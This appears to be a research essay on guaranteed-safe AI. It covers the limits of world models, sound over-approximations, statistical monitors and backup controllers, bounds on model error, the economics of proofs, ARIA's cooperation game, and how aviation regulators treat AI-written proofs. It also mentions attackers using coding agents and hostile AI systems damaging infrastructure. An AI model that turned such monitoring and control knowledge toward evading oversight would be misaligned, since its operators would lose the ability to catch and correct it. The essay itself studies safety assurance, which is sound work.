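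Biology is the hardest case for the guaranteed-safe approach. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate it inside a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state, but Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of one brain. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

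Some software has the same problem. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter thinks it realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It would be far harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database with innocent-looking requests, because the world model would have to include every database the program might reach.

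### Conservative models of narrow domains

The main reply in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is that a world model can be vague as long as it is true. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is correct whether the real figure is 20 or 49. A model that allows everything that can really happen is called a sound over-approximation, and a proof that covers everything such a model allows also covers reality.

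Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and there is no need to simulate a human body. She accepts that this test would rule out some helpful gene therapies. It would also miss DNA that encodes a toxin, which can harm people without infecting them, so a DNA-screening system would need other models too.

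A model can be too loose to be useful. If the cold store's engineers allow for disturbances of up to 1.6, they can no longer prove the store safe, even if the real disturbance never exceeds 1. A model loose enough to include everything people might do could rule out almost every useful action. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations (models that include everything that could happen, and more) are feasible. Another, on the Alignment Forum, asks how anyone could construct one for human psychology.

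Ammann doesn't claim that cheap proofs could extend to physical systems in general. She recommends the approach for domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, and thinks it unpromising for chatbots. The two sides therefore agree about many individual cases but disagree about how much securing the narrow domains could reduce the risk from AI. Ammann expects a large reduction, because secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. Dickson thinks the most serious threats all eventually involve complex surroundings, including people.

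### Monitors and backup controllers

Developers can also watch for signs that the world model is wrong. This is easy in the cold store, where an error of 3 is impossible if disturbances stay within 1. Measuring that error even once proves that the assumption has failed.

Monitoring is harder when the system behaves randomly, because the robot may slip several times in a row by chance. Giacobbe and colleagues treat monitoring as a series of bets against the certificate. Suppose the monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and raises an alarm if it reaches $100. With a fixed stake, it gains 37.5% whenever the robot slips and loses 12.5% whenever the robot moves forwards. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as the model assumes, the average gain is zero, and by the gambler's rule the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If the robot actually slips half the time from the start,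 the money grows by nearly 10% a step, and the alarm goes off after about 50 steps. In their experiments, basing the bets more on recent observations and nearby states made the monitor better at detecting local problems, such as one steep slope.

An alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The system checks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup before it would enter a state from which the backup couldn't recover. With this design, developers also don't have to prove the advanced controller safe over a long period.

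A simpler version, which switches after the alarm, would save the goods in the cold store. Suppose the store has a second cooling unit that is expensive to run but removes three-quarters of the error each minute:

x' = 0.25x + w.

If the disturbance reaches 2, the main controller can let the error rise from 2 to 3. The monitor then switches to the backup, and the next error is at most 0.25 × 3 + 2 = 2.75. The goods survive a disturbance twice as large as the original proof allowed. But a disturbance of 2.1 could take the error from 2 to 3.1 before the backup started. The backup therefore raises the limit on disturbances, but somebody still needs to verify that limit by measurement. A backup also can't undo some actions, such as mailing a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer.

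The critic who dismissed over-approximations liked the idea of monitoring, but thought it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional, and calling the result "guaranteed" makes it easy to assume that no conditions apply.

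### How much data a bound on model error needs

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the world model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula gives a 92% chance of a safe day and practically no assurance for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion.

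To show from operating records alone that ε is this small, the developers would need about 9.4 billion independent steps without an error. This follows from the rule that if the model makes no errors in N independent steps, one can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. One demonstration project would take about 300 years to run that many steps, though 300 similar installations could do it in a year.

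Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But by the same arithmetic, a car that failed once every million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. They also warn that the record could become misleading if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

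Physical limits can replace some of this data. An engineer who knows the size of the cold store's door and the hottest weather on record can calculate roughly how much heat could enter. Conservative bounds like this are probably the only practical way to get very small probabilities for a system that hasn't been running for long.

### What better AI can and cannot supply

Dickson doubts that even human-level AI would help much with modelling in time. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and that adding AI experts wouldn't necessarily produce a breakthrough. Ammann expects AI to help sooner, by drafting parts of a world model for experts to audit and by finding cases where the model gives surprising results. Her view seems more plausible for engineered systems, where the knowledge exists but has to be written down formally, and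 Dickson's for biology, where much of the knowledge doesn't exist yet.

Steve Omohundro, who has proposed a related approach with the physicist Max Tegmark, is more optimistic still. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers have formal models based on them. Another commenter replies that engineers take many of their models from measurements, and overbuild to protect against effects they can't model well. The commenter argues that somebody who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze couldn't predict how it freezes under pressure. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, a prover can't derive from them how often drivers leave a door open.

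The difficulties therefore respond very differently to better AI:

| Difficulty | What better AI could do | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Finding certificates | Most of the work, since a verifier rejects bad ones | Nothing, once there is a world model |
| Verifying large networks | Build better verifiers and networks that are easier to verify | Nothing, but the number of cases may still be too large |
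| Writing world models | Much of the drafting, where the science is known | Measurements to set the model's values |
| Limiting the model's error | Choose more informative tests and make better use of the results | Physical limits or long operating records |
| Predicting how people will respond to the system | Suggest possibilities | Observations after deployment |
| Confirming that the installed machine matches the proof | Analyse inspection data | Access to the machine |

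Ammann's example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind shows how far measurement and learning can go without a guarantee. Its developers trained it entirely in a simulation fitted to data. They used three extra springs to approximate the soft rubber on the bat, which was the hardest part to simulate. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error had no proven limit.

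Much of the data for a first world model can come from systems that don't use AI. A grid operator already records demand, weather and equipment failures, and could share those records without buying any proofs. The operator could also let an AI controller make recommendations for a year while people stayed in charge, and compare the world model's predictions with what happened. But these records can't show how the grid behaves once the AI controller is in charge, or how electricity traders change their behaviour to profit from patterns in its decisions. To find that out, the operator has to let the controller act, preferably with a backup that works even when the world model is wrong.

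## Whether cheaper proofs would make guaranteed-safe AI competitive

A grid operator with a good world model and a backup controller still has to decide whether a safety guarantee is worth the price. The alternative is an AI system that its developers have tested but not verified, and the progress that makes proofs cheaper also improves that system.

### When a proof is worth buying

Suppose a system has probability p₀ of a costly failure without a proof and p₁ with one. The failure would cost the buyer L, and the proof would save review work worth R. The proof is worth buying if it costs less than

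(p₀ − p₁) · L + R.

If L is $5 million and the proof lowers the probability of failure from 4% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $150,000. A $100,000 proof is worth buying even if it saves nothing on review. But if AI-assisted testing has already cut the risk to 2%, the proof prevents an expected loss of only $50,000, and the buyer should pay $100,000 only if the proof also saves at least $50,000 on review.

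AI can also help attackers, which makes proofs more valuable again:

| Situation | Risk without a proof | Risk with a proof | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 4% | 1% | $150,000 |
| AI-assisted testing | 2% | 1% | $50,000 |
| AI-assisted testing, with attackers who double both risks | 4% | 2% | $100,000 |

The price of the proof is falling at the same time. At the slow end of the estimates for AI in general, prices fall fivefold a year. If the price of the proof fell that fast, the $100,000 proof would cost $20,000 a year later, and testing would have to reduce the $50,000 benefit by more than 60% to make it a bad purchase. But if finding the proof accounts for only 70% of the price and the other costs stay the same, the proof would still cost $44,000, and a reduction of more than 12% would be enough.

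The review savings could be large. Kleppmann hopes developers will ignore AI-written code that comes with a proof, much as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. They would still have to review the specification, so the savings would be smaller for a system whose requirements are long or disputed.

L is the buyer's loss, which may be much smaller than the total harm. Suppose an AI system could do $1 billion of damage, and a proof would lower the probability of that damage by a tenth of a percentage point. The proof is worth $1 million to society. A company with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the proof is worth at most $50,000 to the company. Cheaper proofs make this problem less serious but don't remove it. Compulsory insurance, or a customer who insists on a proof, could bring the two values closer together.

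### How AI progress changes the alternatives

AI is making unverified software much cheaper to write. Ammann's May 2026 thesis for ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Results from everyday programming are mixed. A Strange Attractor cites one study in which AI made programmers 56% faster and another in which it made them 19% slower, though both used models that are now outdated.

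Proofs can become more attractive even when ordinary software gets cheaper too. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to write and five times as much with verification, so the buyer pays $400,000 extra for the proof. If AI makes both versions ten times cheaper, the verified one still costs five times as much, but the extra is only $40,000. Buyers compare this extra cost with the loss the proof would prevent, so more of them should choose the proof.

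System size is a bigger problem. A Strange Attractor combines the limited data from seL4 and similar projects and finds that proof effort seems to grow with the square of the amount of code. If AI makes code and proofs ten times cheaper, and developers respond by building systems ten times as large, the code costs the same as before but the proofs cost ten times as much. Developers can limit this increase by dividing a system into parts with simple connections, or by verifying only the critical parts, as the HACMS teams did, but a competitor that skips the proofs doesn't have to accept either restriction.

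AI-assisted testing has also improved quickly. In August 2025 DARPA finished its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs for bugs that the organisers had planted. The finalists found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A company could buy hundreds of such searches for the price of the $100,000 proof, although no number of searches can show that a program has no bugs left.

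Rewriting software in a safer language is another alternative to formal verification, and AI makes both cheaper. According to A Strange Attractor, about 70% of security vulnerabilities involve memory safety, and languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors without a proof about each program. If memory-safety errors accounted for 70% of the 4% risk in the example, a rewrite might reduce the risk to around 1.2%. A proof that reduced it further to 1% would then be worth only $10,000.

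The main effect in the other direction comes from attackers. A Strange Attractor reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign, and that coding agents can help find flaws in live blockchain programs worth millions of dollars. Whether this ability raises or lowers the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first. Dalrymple points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires, so more attackers can reach them.

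These examples show the direction of each effect but not its size for a typical buyer, so we can't say whether AI has so far made proofs more or less worth buying overall. The answer probably differs between buyers. Attackers can try an online system millions of times and will eventually find rare flaws, whereas a machine with no network connection mostly faces accidents, which testing handles better.

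Guaranteed-safe AI has its best chance where regulators prohibit unverified AI, because there it competes with the existing way of doing the job. If AI control would save a grid operator $10 million a year and regulators will permit it only with a guarantee, a $1 million proof pays for itself in weeks, however good testing has become. This advantage disappears if regulators decide that testing is enough.

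### ARIA's cooperation model

Competitiveness also affects whether rival countries or companies could agree to restrict powerful AI to systems with safety guarantees. In his 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple argued that such an agreement could hold if the safe route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He based this on a two-player game in which each side chooses safe design or mainstream AI.

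If both choose safe design, they share the benefits almost equally. If only one does, the other will very probably win the race. An accident with AI is worth nothing to anybody, and safe design makes one less likely. But safe design also costs money, because for the first T years it earns only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would. Over the whole future, safe design therefore keeps a fraction

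α = γ^T + (1 − γ^T) · α₀

of mainstream AI's value. Here γ discounts later income at 5.33% a year, the American interest rate when Dalrymple wrote. The term γ^T is the share of value that arrives after the restrictions end. If T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%, α is about 66%.

A simplified version of the game shows roughly where the 15 years and 5% come from. Suppose safe design never causes an accident, while mainstream AI causes one half the time, a figure that Dalrymple defends as the least confident guess. If winning with mainstream AI is worth 1, a player who breaks the agreement expects 0.5. A player who keeps it expects about α. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if α is above 0.5, which limits how long the safe route can take:

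| Value earned along the way (α₀) | Longest the safe route can take |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3 years |
| 5% | 14.4 years |
| 10% | 15.6 years |
| 20% | 18.9 years |

In this version, the length of the route matters much more than its early earnings. A 13-year route would be acceptable even with no early earnings. For a 15-year route with early earnings of 5%, doubling the earnings raises α from 49% to 51%, while shortening the route to 10 years raises it to 62%.

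Cheaper proofs therefore help most if they bring forward the date when safe systems can do everything people want from AI. They won't change that date much if the slowest work is building world models or getting regulators to accept them. Their effect on α₀ is also uncertain, because α₀ is a ratio. If general AI progress doubles what safe systems earn but triples what mainstream AI could earn, α₀ falls by a third.

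The time limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If mainstream AI causes an accident only 20% of the time, breaking the agreement becomes much more tempting, and the limit falls to about four and a half years. If the players discount the future at 1% a year, the limit rises from 14.4 years to about 75. People who disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about whether cheap proofs could make cooperation possible, even if they agree about the price of proofs.

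A stable agreement may also never begin, because in the simplified game a player who expects the other to race does better by racing too. Dalrymple wanted the tools to be open source partly so that the players could check each other's proofs. But each would also need to know that the other was running the certified system and had no uncertified one elsewhere, which a proof checker can't establish. ARIA came to doubt that a timely agreement was likely even as AI progressed, so evidently more was needed than cheaper proofs.

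### How a regulator might treat an AI-written proof

Even free proofs would be of limited use to an aircraft maker if the authorities ignored them. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has a formal methods supplement, DO-333. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explains that DO-333 lets companies count formal methods towards certification without justifying them as an alternative to the usual approach.

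The company may also have to qualify its tools, which means showing that they are reliable enough for their purpose. The requirements depend on the harm the software could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor), and on how a mistake in the tool could affect it. Tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least. The slides *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* list the level required in each case:

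| What the tool does | Software level A | Software level B | Software level C | Software level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks software, and its result replaces other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only checks software | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an AI system writes level A software and a proof that the software meets its requirements. The AI system's output goes into the aircraft, so on its own the system would need TQL-1, which would be very hard to achieve. *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that AI gives probabilistic results, while qualification expects predictable tools. It concludes that a person must stay involved until the standard changes.

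A company could avoid qualifying the AI system by using a proof checker. As Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015), a tool doesn't need qualification if the company verifies its output by other means that meet the standard. The company could instead qualify the checker at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if it wanted the proof to replace other work.

Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, built such an arrangement for Kind 2, a complicated program that automatically proves safety properties. One of their examples is a component whose output starts at 1 and at each step becomes the larger of its previous value and the sum of two inputs. The statement "the output is at least 1" can serve as a certificate for the claim that the output is always positive. A checker has to confirm that the statement is true at the start, that each step keeps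 it true, and that it implies the claim. It doesn't matter how Kind 2 found the statement, or whether a language model found it instead.

They also had to check the translation from the engineer's model into logic, because a certificate about the wrong model would be useless. They had Kind 2 prove that its translation behaved the same way as one from a tool that another team had written independently. This is good evidence that the translation is right, though both teams could have made the same mistake.

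Europe's aviation regulator has since stated a similar principle for AI tools. EASA (2026) says that tools may not need qualification if people or other tools "fully and independently" verify their outputs. EASA didn't mention proofs, but an AI-written proof that passes a qualified checker seems to fit the principle well. A regulator might therefore care very little about who or what wrote the proof.

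It is less clear how much other work the proof would replace. Pothon warns that a company gets less credit for verifying the output of an unqualified code generator than for qualifying the generator, and that verifying the output doesn't let it reduce its testing. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* says formal methods can complement or replace tests under DO-333, though AbsInt sells verification tools and has an interest in this reading. The slides *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* warn that confidence in one check can lead a company to skip others that serve a different purpose. For example, a proof about source code doesn't show that the compiled program works on the aircraft's processor.

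The regulator would still have to consider whether the specification is right. If the same model wrote both the program and the specification, both could contain the same misreading of the requirement, and the proof would still pass. Pothon says that two tools count as dissimilar only if they don't share components that could cause the same error in both. A regulator could reasonably apply the same principle and require a person or an unrelated system to write or review the specification.

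For an AI controller, EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the limits of its intended operation are and how its operators will notice when conditions drift from the training data. For guaranteed-safe AI, these are largely questions about the world model, and using a qualified proof checker doesn't resolve them.

EASA's outline of AI assurance covers requirements, data, robustness tests and monitoring, but it doesn't require formal proofs. If regulators approve AI systems on that basis, systems without proofs will be able to enter markets that might otherwise have been open only to guaranteed-safe AI. Suppliers of guaranteed-safe AI would then have to persuade regulators to reward proofs, for example by requiring fewer tests or allowing more autonomy.

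### What early customers could still supply

Getting a proof accepted costs money too. In the earlier example, AI-assisted testing had reduced the value of the proof to $50,000. If the first buyer had to spend $60,000 persuading a regulator to accept it, the buyer would lose money even if the proof were free. If ten buyers could share that cost, each would pay $6,000.

Aviation's experience suggests that the first buyers may not pay for this work themselves. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, people expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 contained, so in 2012 NASA assigned Boeing and Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, to produce worked examples for applicants and authorities. Companies had also rarely qualified formal methods tools. According to NASA's *DO-330 case studies*, the American aviation authority encouraged NASA to fund a simulated qualification, which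 ran between 2014 and 2016, and NASA published the results. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017) examined both qualifying the model checker, Kind 2, and checking its certificates with a qualified checker.

A simulation can show applicants what documents to write, but it doesn't oblige a regulator to approve anything. That takes a company with a real product. Other things that guaranteed-safe AI needs also depend on customers to different degrees:

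| What is needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Certification precedents | Public agencies can fund simulations, but only a real application produces a decision |
| Qualified tools | Toolmakers, if they expect enough buyers |
| Accepted specifications | Customers, regulators and standards committees together |
| Operating records | Only organisations that run the system |
| Procurement rules | Governments and other large buyers |

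Qualified tools are the easiest of these to share. AbsInt sells support kits for qualifying its products, including Astrée, the tool that checked the A340's flight-control code. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, companies can apply aviation's tool guidance, DO-330, in other industries. Work done to qualify a proof checker for an aircraft might therefore save money for a railway, although the railway's regulator would still have to accept it.

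Specifications and operating records are harder to transfer. A second grid operator could reuse the first one's definition of a dangerous overload, but not its description of local equipment. Operating records are also hard to collect quickly. An operator can collect them faster by installing more copies of the system, but it needs some confidence in the system first.

A procurement rule can also make a proof worth more to a supplier. Ammann's thesis calls a proof "only worth as much as the set of parties willing to act on it". If a government will buy only systems with proofs, a supplier without one would lose the whole contract. A proof that prevents $50,000 of expected losses might then be worth millions. But such a rule is practical only if bidders can produce the proofs and people agree on what counts as one.

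### Whether to start before proofs are cheap

These institutions tend to develop slowly. The committee that updated aviation's software standard worked from 2005 to 2011, and NASA's study of tool qualification appeared in 2017. Work on AI standards has also been slow so far. Aviation's standards bodies published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021, and ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists the resulting standard as due at the end of 2026. EASA was still collecting comments on its latest draft AI guidance in August 2026. A price that fell fivefold a year would have fallen about 3,000-fold between 2021 and 2026.

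The best argument for early customers is that the models which make proofs very cheap will also be able to run grids, factories and laboratories without any guarantee. If regulators and operators wait for cheap proofs before starting work on specifications and certification, and that work takes five years, unverified AI will have five years to become established. Operators will have trained their staff on it, built other systems around it and collected good records of its performance. Guaranteed-safe AI would then have to be better than a familiar product as well as affordable.

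Starting early also has drawbacks. A customer who pays $1 million for a proof that will cost $40,000 in two years has spent $960,000 to get it sooner. Early rules might suit today's methods and obstruct better ones. Both problems are smaller if the early projects are small. A regulator can learn how to assess a proof from one modest component, and a standards committee can discuss a specification before anyone has proved anything about it. Starting where approval is quick also makes sense. One of Dalrymple's reasons for turning to cybersecurity was that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

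The way regulators develop rules affects how much early customers matter. European regulators have tried to write general guidance before approving the first AI applications, while American regulators have started with individual applications. The first applicant probably has more influence under the American approach, because its case helps shape the rules. In Europe, a company that wants proofs to count as evidence may achieve more by commenting on draft guidance.

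The main reply is that this preparation is unnecessary, because buyers will adopt proofs quickly once they are cheap. Developers took up AI coding tools within a few years without waiting for special institutions. If those tools return a proof with the code, many developers will use verified software without deciding to buy it. Kleppmann's prediction that formal verification will become mainstream fits this view, although he gave no data on adoption.

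Free verified software has a less encouraging record. A Strange Attractor describes miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections that researchers developed over ten years. Few people use it, while its unverified rival OpenSSL remains popular. One reason is that miTLS offers programmers a different set of functions, so switching means rewriting every application that uses OpenSSL. AI could do much of that rewriting, so miTLS isn't conclusive evidence against quick adoption.

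Quick adoption seems likely for new software that nobody has to certify, but much less likely for infrastructure, where operators can be slow to install even critical security patches because they have to avoid interruptions. Those operators are also among the most important customers for guaranteed-safe AI.

An inexpensive test of the reply would be to produce verified versions of popular free libraries, such as SQLite or libcurl, with the same functions and speed as the originals. Users could switch without paying, rewriting their applications or asking a regulator. If most still didn't switch, something other than the price of proofs had probably been holding them back.
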